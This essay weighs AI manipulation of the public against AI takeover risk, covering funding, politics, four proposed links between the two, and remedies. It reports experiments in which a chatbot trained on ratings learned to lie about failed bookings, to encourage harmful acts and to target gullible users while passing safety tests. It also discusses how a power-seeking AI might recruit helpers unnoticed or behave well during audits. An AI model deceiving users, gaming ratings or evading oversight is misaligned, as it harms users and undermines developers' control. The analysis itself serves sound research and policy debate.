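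However, both companies reserve their thresholds for very large harms, and most manipulation is too small or too scattered to reach them. If a gang used a chatbot to swindle 100,000 pensioners out of $1,000 each, the pensioners would lose $100 million, but OpenAI's definition of severe damage starts at more than a thousand times that. California's law on frontier models has a lower threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but the harm has to come from a single incident. Twenty such gangs would steal $2 billion in total without any one incident reaching that threshold. A feed built for engagement may never cause a distinct incident, because any harm it does comes in small amounts each day.

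A company can still work on a danger for which it has set no threshold. OpenAI's investigators traced the smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi after the company had removed persuasion from its framework. But an investigator who finds a troll farm can only close its accounts, whereas a threshold can keep a model off the market. Closing accounts doesn't make a model less persuasive, and the gap between two versions of GPT-4o showed that persuasiveness depends partly on the model.

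Work on preventing a takeover has also lost support inside OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that would work out how to control superintelligent AI. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and the company broke the team up. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This suggests that OpenAI's products are more likely than its fear of a takeover to draw effort away from work against manipulation.

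### Where the money went

The people who cut American work on foreign influence mostly explained why. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, had about 120 staff and a budget of $61 million a year. Republicans accused it of censoring conservatives, and it closed in December 2024 because Congress didn't renew its authority. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, made the same accusation when he shut its smaller successor in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, saying she wanted to free resources for more pressing priorities and prevent abuses by prosecutors.

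Universities lost money for the same reason. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began to cancel hundreds of research grants, including many on misinformation. It said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to restrict Americans' speech. In 2024, after lawsuits and a congressional investigation, Stanford had already cut back its Internet Observatory, one of the best-known groups studying influence operations.

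The platforms made the research harder. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which showed researchers and journalists what was spreading on Facebook. Five months later it dropped its American fact-checking programme, and Mark Zuckerberg complained that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. A study like the one by Eady and colleagues, who matched a survey to the posts in people's Twitter feeds, would now be much more expensive.

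Talk of takeover didn't cause these cuts, because the people who made them belonged to, or supported, a movement that regarded research on misinformation as censorship. The timing alone doesn't rule it out, since most of the cuts came after the extinction statement of 2023. But the movement's leader, Donald Trump, also rejects the idea of takeover. Two days after Amodei's essay, he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported.

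Funding for AI safety grew over the same years, but it came from different sources. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest charitable funder, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety. Spent on countering foreign influence instead, that money would have replaced about eight months of the Global Engagement Center's budget. The comparison is rough, since the centre ran programmes abroad as well as paying for research, but it suggests how much larger the government's role was.

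Some of the money raised by fear of catastrophe has paid for research on manipulation. In 2023, when alarm about extinction was at its height, Britain's government set up what is now the AI Security Institute with an initial £100 million. Two years later, researchers there led the largest experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. Without that alarm, Britain might not have set up the institute.

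Foundations that care more about present harms also increased their giving. In November 2023 ten of them, including the MacArthur and Ford foundations, announced $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. In October 2025 a partly overlapping group pledged $500 million over five years to shape AI's effects on areas such as democracy, work and education. Only part of this money can be for work on manipulation, but the donors don't seem to have been distracted by the risk of extinction. Grant records from 2023 also showed no obvious loss of funding for organisations that campaign on present harms.

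If Leicht is right, efforts against takeover may soon have far more political money than efforts against manipulation. Leicht expects employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich as those companies go public, and many of them to spend some of the money on the politics of AI safety. Only a handful of advocacy groups are in a position to use it. Nearly all of that money would be new, though, so manipulation's share would shrink even if the groups working on it lost no funding. Leicht also notes that heavy spending by the industry has already led some candidates to stop commenting on AI, which hurts both causes.

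If talk of takeover has drawn anything away from research on influence, it is most likely researchers. A graduate student who would have studied troll farms in 2018 may now study deceptive language models. That choice doesn't appear in any budget, so it is harder to trace than a grant, and someone would have to follow researchers' careers to find out whether such a shift has happened.

### Rivals or allies?

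Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, used to agree with the critics that talk of takeover was a distraction. In 2023 he and two co-authors asked in an essay whether avoiding extinction was really an urgent priority. When Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments in 2025, he said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

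Narayanan separated the effect on individual opinion, which the experiments had tested, from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy. He thought the fear about coalitions had not come true either, and that people working on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

His main example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It made developers of the largest models report the results of safety tests, told officials to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content, and dealt with discrimination by automated systems. A stronger example came in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop states from regulating AI for years. Child-safety campaigners, musicians, state officials and AI safety groups had all opposed the plan. It would have threatened state laws on both deepfakes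 and frontier models, so the two camps each had reason to want it defeated.

AI safety campaigners could use more supporters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly white men, some with signs that few passers-by would have understood. The article argues that broadening its base may be the only way for the movement to get what it wants. People who are angry about scams or addictive chatbots are obvious potential supporters.

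By October 2026 Narayanan was again warning about the effects of takeover talk, this time with Sayash Kapoor. They think that those who warn of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that the warnings make AI less safe. But they agree with the people they criticise that governments spend far too little on protection against rare disasters. A 2019 report put the cost of preparing properly for a pandemic at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, and even after Covid only a fraction of that money arrived.

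They object that Coxon's prediction drew far more attention than the summer's real break-ins by AI agents. They regard AI as amplifying weaknesses societies already have, and they also object to the habit of treating the results as faults in the AI for its developers to fix.

The second objection applies well to manipulation. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, as its developers would have wanted, and the campaign went ahead anyway. Developers can train their own models to refuse, but they can't stop an operator from using someone else's. Newspapers that people trust and platforms that remove fake accounts would help against a campaign written by any model or by hand.

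The first objection is weaker, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of pandemics shows. Experts gave governments sober warnings with precise costs, and governments mostly ignored them. Coxon's warning was neither sober nor precise, and within three months members of Congress had written the two strongest AI bills yet. Hashim and colleagues say that vague statements have turned into bills that tackle the risks in the past few months. Those bills may not make anyone safer, but the more measured approach had produced much less. Narayanan used to think that talk of extinction hurt other causes, but he gave up that complaint, and he and Kapoor now argue that it hurts the cause of safety itself.

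Some people who fear a takeover make the opposite complaint, that arguments about bias and misinformation turned "safety" into a partisan word. As a result, they say, Republicans who might have listened to a warning about superintelligence took it for another attempt to police speech. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has complained that smaller present-day issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Others in that camp are wary of broad alliances because people can share a slogan while wanting different things.

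There is evidence for this complaint too. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order, and with it both the safety tests and the guidance on labelling. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name four months later.

But work on catastrophic risk survived the quarrel much better than work on misinformation. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that told officials to remove references to misinformation from the government's main guide to AI risks. It also called for testing frontier models for dangers to national security, and for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. In June 2026, according to Buchanan, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary vetting of advanced models. Hashim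 and colleagues report that by December a White House task force had given the developers of those models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

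## Are present manipulation and AI takeover connected?

The two camps would have more reason to work together if manipulation and takeover were connected, and people have proposed four connections. First, both dangers could come from software that pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want. Second, an AI system seeking power could get it by persuading people. Third, manipulation could slowly weaken the institutions meant to keep AI under control. Fourth, a small group of people could use AI both to manipulate the public and to seize power. The first connection has the best support, although nearly all the experiments behind it used simulated people. The other three are mostly arguments about what might happen. Even if all four connections are real, a remedy for one danger often does little about the other, and some remedies could make things worse.

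### A stand-in for what people want

A video platform can't measure whether a video did its viewer any good, so it counts clicks or minutes. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, the Berkeley computer scientist explained that AI developers have similarly spent decades giving machines objectives and leaving the machines to find ways to achieve them. If an objective isn't quite what people want, a more capable machine can do more damage. On this view, a feed that makes its users angry and a superintelligent system that takes over are mild and extreme cases of the same mistake.

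Russell's present-day example is the recommender system, the software that picks what people see on social media. He argues that software trained to maximise clicks can get more of them by learning what each person likes and also by changing it. People with extreme views are more predictable, so software that nudged its users towards extremes would guess their clicks correctly more often, even though it had no political preference.

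Whether a feed gets more clicks by changing people's tastes depends on the period over which it is trained to maximise them. Suppose a man with moderate views sees 100 posts a day and clicks on ten. If the feed shows him angrier posts, he clicks on only eight, but after 30 days his tastes have changed and he clicks on 15. Over 90 days, the original feed gets 900 clicks. The angrier feed gets 240 in the first month and 900 in the next two, for a total of 1,140. Software trained to maximise each day's clicks would therefore keep the original feed, while software trained to maximise the 90-day total would show him the angrier posts. X's published formula, which scores posts by the reactions they are likely to get, is closer to maximising daily clicks.

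Researchers have tested the idea on simulated users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, simulated users whose tastes shifted with what they saw. Software trained for long-term engagement drove those tastes towards a single point, and software that planned only one step ahead did so less strongly. When the users saw random items, their tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) found that a standard learning algorithm could also learn to shift simulated users' tastes.

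Both teams simulated users whose tastes the software could change, so their results show that software will exploit changeable tastes where they exist, but not how changeable real people's tastes are. Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice. Russell told the senators that secrecy at the social media companies made large experiments impossible. Outsiders have since run some, but the change of views they found on X probably came from users following new activists, which isn't evidence that the software made people easier to predict. Russell's example explains the mechanism well, but nobody has shown that feeds work this way on real people.

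Williams and colleagues experimented with a chatbot more like the ones people use now. They began with a small model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. It talked to users played by another language model, which also supplied the users' ratings. The researchers retrained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to more users, and repeated the cycle, without ever telling it to deceive anyone.

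Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. In one set of conversations, users wanted to book a flight or something similar, and the booking software returned an error that they couldn't see. They gave the chatbot poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another set, users talked to it as they might to a therapist. Users who wanted to take drugs or steal rated encouragement highly, so it learned to encourage them. It also learned to leave out the bad consequences when people asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree with political opinions however extreme.

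At first, every user in the therapy conversations rewarded bad advice, which isn't realistic. So Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of users do so, and described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users from their backgrounds and gave harmful advice almost only to them, even when the descriptions no longer said they were gullible.

Attempts to fix the problem partly backfired. Adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, reduced the harm in the therapy conversations only a little but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings and learned to put people off travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit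 New York in such weather. The version that harmed only 2 per cent of users scored the same on tests for flattery and toxic language as the model had before the training.

These results support part of the case for fearing a takeover. Software with an imperfect objective can develop harmful strategies that its developers didn't want and that general tests miss, and it can switch to subtler ones when developers block the obvious ones. If that happens with a small model trained on thumbs-up ratings, people who worry about more capable systems have a reason to think that good behaviour in tests proves little.

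The results don't support the rest of the case. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and when the researchers tried up to ten, the training became unstable and the harm didn't grow much. A takeover would need a system that pursued a goal for much longer and resisted correction, and nothing in these experiments rewarded the model for gaining power or staying switched on. In its written reasoning, the model almost always justified the bad advice as good for the user. That doesn't suggest a plot, but a model's written reasons are an unreliable guide to what it is doing.

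OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o showed that training on approval can also go wrong with real users. But OpenAI was able to withdraw that update, while people who warn of a takeover are worried about a system that its developers can't withdraw.

### Persuasion as a route to power

An AI attempting a takeover may need help from people, since a program can't carry a crate of chips into a building and may need an engineer to give it a password. Persuasion is one way to get that help. If a takeover depended on persuasion, research on how chatbots manipulate people now would also be research on how to prevent a takeover.

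The experiments on political persuasion are a poor guide here, because they measure how far a conversation shifts the average person's views. A system seeking power might need only a few helpers in the right jobs, but it would also have to avoid being reported. If it asked 100,000 people for a favour that would help it escape control, and one in 1,000 agreed, it would gain 100 helpers, but 99,900 people would have refused. If one in 100 of those reported the request, the developer would receive 999 warnings.

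Better targeting would change that. If a system could pick out 1,000 people of whom one in ten would agree, it would gain the same 100 helpers with only 900 refusals, and the developer would receive only nine warnings. The chatbot that learned to single out 2 per cent of its users is therefore more relevant to takeover than the average shift in opinion. Such a system might approach people who are already sympathetic, since chatbots in the petition experiments got signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause. Someone attached to a companion chatbot, and angry that its maker plans to retire it, might not need much persuading to help it.

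Russell thinks language models may pick up aims of their own in training, because they learn by imitating text that people often wrote to win a vote, sell something or get married. His example is the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which called itself Sydney. Without being asked, it spent pages telling the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he didn't love his wife, even though he kept changing the subject. Sydney was persistent but bad at keeping secrets and persuading people. Roose published the conversation, and Microsoft limited chats to five prompts.

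A system might also get what it needs without persuading anyone. If it can break into computers, it can steal a password instead of tricking someone into revealing it. Making people harder to fool would then block only one route to a takeover.

### Slow damage

Stories about a takeover usually involve a single event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk, in which an abrupt, enormous event causes human extinction or an irreversible decline. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, since each car's exhaust adds little, but the total matters.

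Her illustration is set in 2040, when deepfakes and tailored propaganda have made rational public discussion nearly impossible. Criminals can hack household devices, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of manipulation have left them unable to agree on what has happened or whom to trust, so they can't organise a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

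In this story, manipulation stops people from recovering from a blackout that it didn't cause. This is a reason to worry about influence operations even when they change few votes, because they may still wear away trust that a country will need in an emergency. That effect is very hard to measure before the emergency.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without destroying humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread globally, but not that the damage would be permanent, because most of what it disrupted recovered. She also leaves open where the critical thresholds for collapse lie. Until somebody can find one, nobody can tell whether another year of deepfakes brings a collapse closer.

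Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a different kind of slow damage in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has to keep them healthy, educated and more or less willing. Governments funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work, every government could be in that position.

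People could permanently lose their say without any AI system plotting to seize power. Companies adopt AI because their rivals do, states adopt it because other states do, and lonely people adopt it because it responds patiently. Each decision may be sensible, but together they could lead to this loss. It would be an existential catastrophe on the usual definition, and it would look much like a takeover.

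An invented case shows how a poorer supply of information could lead from there to a failure of oversight. Suppose a government uses AI to assess claims for disability benefit, and the system begins to reject people it shouldn't. Today four kinds of people might catch the mistake:

- a clerk who handles the claims and notices the pattern;
- a reporter on the local paper who hears from several families;
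- a member of parliament who gets a pile of angry letters;
- a committee that asks the ministry for an explanation.

Now suppose AI has replaced most of the clerks, and the local paper has laid off most of its reporters because people get their news from chatbots. Machines write so many letters that the member of parliament no longer treats a full postbag as a sign of real anger. The committee uses an AI system to summarise the ministry's reports, which another AI system wrote. All the institutions still exist, and the committee's members may be conscientious, but they don't find out what the ministry is doing.

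If each of the four checks had a 50 per cent chance of catching the mistake, the mistake would get past all of them about 6 per cent of the time. If each chance fell to 20 per cent, it would get past them 41 per cent of the time, nearly seven times as often, even though all four checks were still in place. The same checks would also have to catch it if the system had slowly acquired aims that its developers didn't intend.

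Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice the damage and stop it. They answer that the damage spreads from one institution to another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising to keep politicians and the public on their side. If the government shares out the profits of AI instead, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

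Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds both accounts unlikely because they include only feedback that makes matters worse and hardly anybody in them fights back, whereas real people strike, organise and vote for someone else. The expectation of a takeover could also cause upheaval long before any machine was capable of one, just as a rumour that a bank is about to fail can bring it down by making customers rush to take out their money.

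This is a good criticism of both scenarios as forecasts, and later events gave it some support. Jedlička's paper appeared in August 2026, a month before Jacob Coxon's resignation prompted Congress to start writing bills. But the criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulative risk includes partial recoveries. In her account, resistance can also backfire, as when citizens object to surveillance and the government increases it.

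Another weakness of gradual disempowerment as a link between manipulation and takeover is that the argument depends mainly on machines replacing workers, officials and soldiers. Even if chatbots never deceived anyone, people could lose their influence because nobody needed their labour. Manipulation would make the process harder to see and resist, but ending manipulation wouldn't stop it. Also, most of the influence operations that investigators have caught reached few people, so today's information supply is in better shape than either scenario assumes it will be.

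### Rulers who need fewer helpers

Zeynep Tufekci worried about what people in power would do with AI, and some researchers who study takeover now share that worry. In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues examined how a small group might use AI to seize control of a country. A coup has always needed many people to cooperate, and it fails if enough soldiers refuse to shoot or enough officials stay home. If AI systems did those jobs, their obedience would depend on whoever designed or commanded them.

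Davidson and colleagues described three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Somebody at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that governments and armies later adopted. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and strategy before anyone else could catch up.

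Manipulation is useful at every stage of such a plan. The plotters would want to know who might object, to keep their opponents from trusting one another, and to persuade everyone else that the new arrangement was legal or inevitable. Present influence operations attempt the same things. They can still need hundreds of staff, as the Chinese police campaign did. A regime that could do the same work with ten people would have fewer potential whistleblowers.

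It is less clear whether a coup by people makes a takeover by AI more likely. On one view it does, because the plotters would have to trust AI systems with a great deal of power and could let few people check what the systems were doing. That would give a system with aims of its own an excellent opportunity to take power itself. On another view the two dangers are distinct, because AI systems that seized a country for the plotters would be following orders, while in an AI takeover they would obey nobody. Better methods for making AI obedient would reduce the danger of an AI takeover but might help the plotters.

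### Where the dangers differ

Manipulation and AI takeover may share a cause and still need different remedies, just as lung cancer and heart disease can both result from smoking but are treated differently.

Manipulation and takeover involve different people. Governments, advertising agencies and swindlers run influence operations, and they can use any model that writes well enough. A takeover would most likely begin with the most capable models, which only a few companies can build. The dangers also differ in speed. Manipulation mostly does its damage gradually, so people can learn from one election and do better at the next. They would have no such chance after a decisive takeover.

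Present manipulation and AI takeover differ most in the evidence for them. Researchers can count fake accounts, survey voters and switch off a feed's ranking, but nobody has observed a takeover. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported on AI agents that had acted outside their instructions. Its report weakens the charge that loss of control is purely hypothetical but doesn't prove that a takeover is likely.

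Kasirzadeh wants people to stop treating social and existential risks as separate subjects, but she still recommends different institutions for them. For decisive risk, she proposes central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and an emergency plan. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses that could spread from bank to bank. She thinks the two can work side by side, but a government would have to pay for both.

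### Three remedies

Three common proposals show how far a single policy can serve both purposes.

| Remedy | Against manipulation | Against takeover | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Some help with impersonation | Very little | People may trust whatever has no label |
| Limits on openly released models | Some help, but operators can keep old models | More help, if the limits come early enough | A few companies gain power, and outsiders find research harder |
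| Independent audits | Good, if auditors see how a model treats different users | Good, if auditors see how developers trained it | A shallow audit gives false comfort |

Disclosure rules require companies to say when a person is talking to a machine or looking at something a machine made. Russell wanted enforceable standards for this, along with independent ratings of news sources. Such rules would help a woman who thinks she is talking to her grandson. They would do less to counter persuasion, because Chen and colleagues' chatbot was just as persuasive when it disclosed that it was an AI. Influence operations would ignore the rules, and people might then trust a fake video more because it had no label.

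A label identifying a system as AI does almost nothing to prevent a takeover, because it doesn't restrict what the system can do. It might help if a system tried to recruit helpers by posing as a person, since honest systems would all identify themselves. A rule requiring companies to disclose dangerous behaviour in their own tests would help much more, but that would be a separate law.

Limits on open models involve a harder trade-off. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it can't withdraw or correct the model or see what people do with it. That is a strong reason for restraint if the model might be hard to control. Restraint could also keep future models away from people who run influence operations. But those people already have models that write well, including some small enough to run on a laptop, and new limits can't take those away.

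The limits could also do harm. If only a few companies and governments had powerful models, a small group could more easily use them against everyone else, which is one of the dangers Davidson and colleagues describe. The limits would also hinder research. Williams and colleagues retrained models that Meta and Google had released openly. They couldn't have run their experiments with access only to a finished chatbot through a website, and everyone, including people worried about takeover, would have lost some useful evidence.

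Independent audits are the best of the three for both purposes, provided that the auditors have enough access. The chatbot that exploited 2 per cent of its users would have passed an audit that measured its average behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that the harm showed up mainly when they tested the model on conversations like those in its training, which usually only the developer has. Auditors would therefore need the developer's records to compare how the model treated different kinds of people. With the same access, they could look for unintended aims or a secret loyalty. To audit feeds, they would need the kind of data that Russell asked Congress to open to researchers.

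Audits also have limits. Nobody can audit a model that a police unit runs on its own computers. A capable enough model might recognise an audit and behave well until it ended. Auditing models one at a time would also miss gradual disempowerment, because every system might be doing exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's role in society instead, for example by tracking how many big corporate decisions AI systems make and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. They add that nobody has a convincing plan for what to do if the results are bad.

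### Attempts to bring the camps together

People were trying to settle this dispute before most of the public had heard of it. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides presentists and futurists, and argued that a better dividing line was between those who develop AI out of intellectual interest and those who do so for the good of society. Presentists and futurists who cared about society would then be on the same side.

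Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was a mistake to treat the two sets of worries as disconnected, and that people who worked on one had good reason to take the other seriously. That argument is easy to accept but doesn't commit anyone to anything. Stix and Maas (2021) proposed something more practical in *Bridging the gap*. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from legal theory, in which people support the same decision for different reasons without trying to settle the reasons. For example, two neighbours can sign the same petition for a lower speed limit, one because she has small children and the other because he hates the noise.

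In 2023, during the argument over the pause letter, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher asked both sides to stop confusing the question of how likely and serious a risk is with the question of who benefits when people talk about it. They warned that if the sides couldn't discuss risks properly, society might manage neither the near risks nor the distant ones.

None of these proposals ended the dispute. Cooperation since then has most resembled what Stix and Maas suggested, although there is no sign that their paper caused it. The groups that helped defeat the plan to stop American states from regulating AI had little in common except their opposition to it. The European code of practice lists both loss of control and harmful manipulation, and a company can follow it without deciding which is worse.

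Such agreements work while the parties want the same decision, as they did when the question was whether states could regulate AI at all. They would be harder to maintain in a vote on restricting open models. Somebody who fears a takeover might support the restriction, while somebody who fears the power of a few large companies might oppose it, and each would vote for the reasons they had agreed not to discuss.
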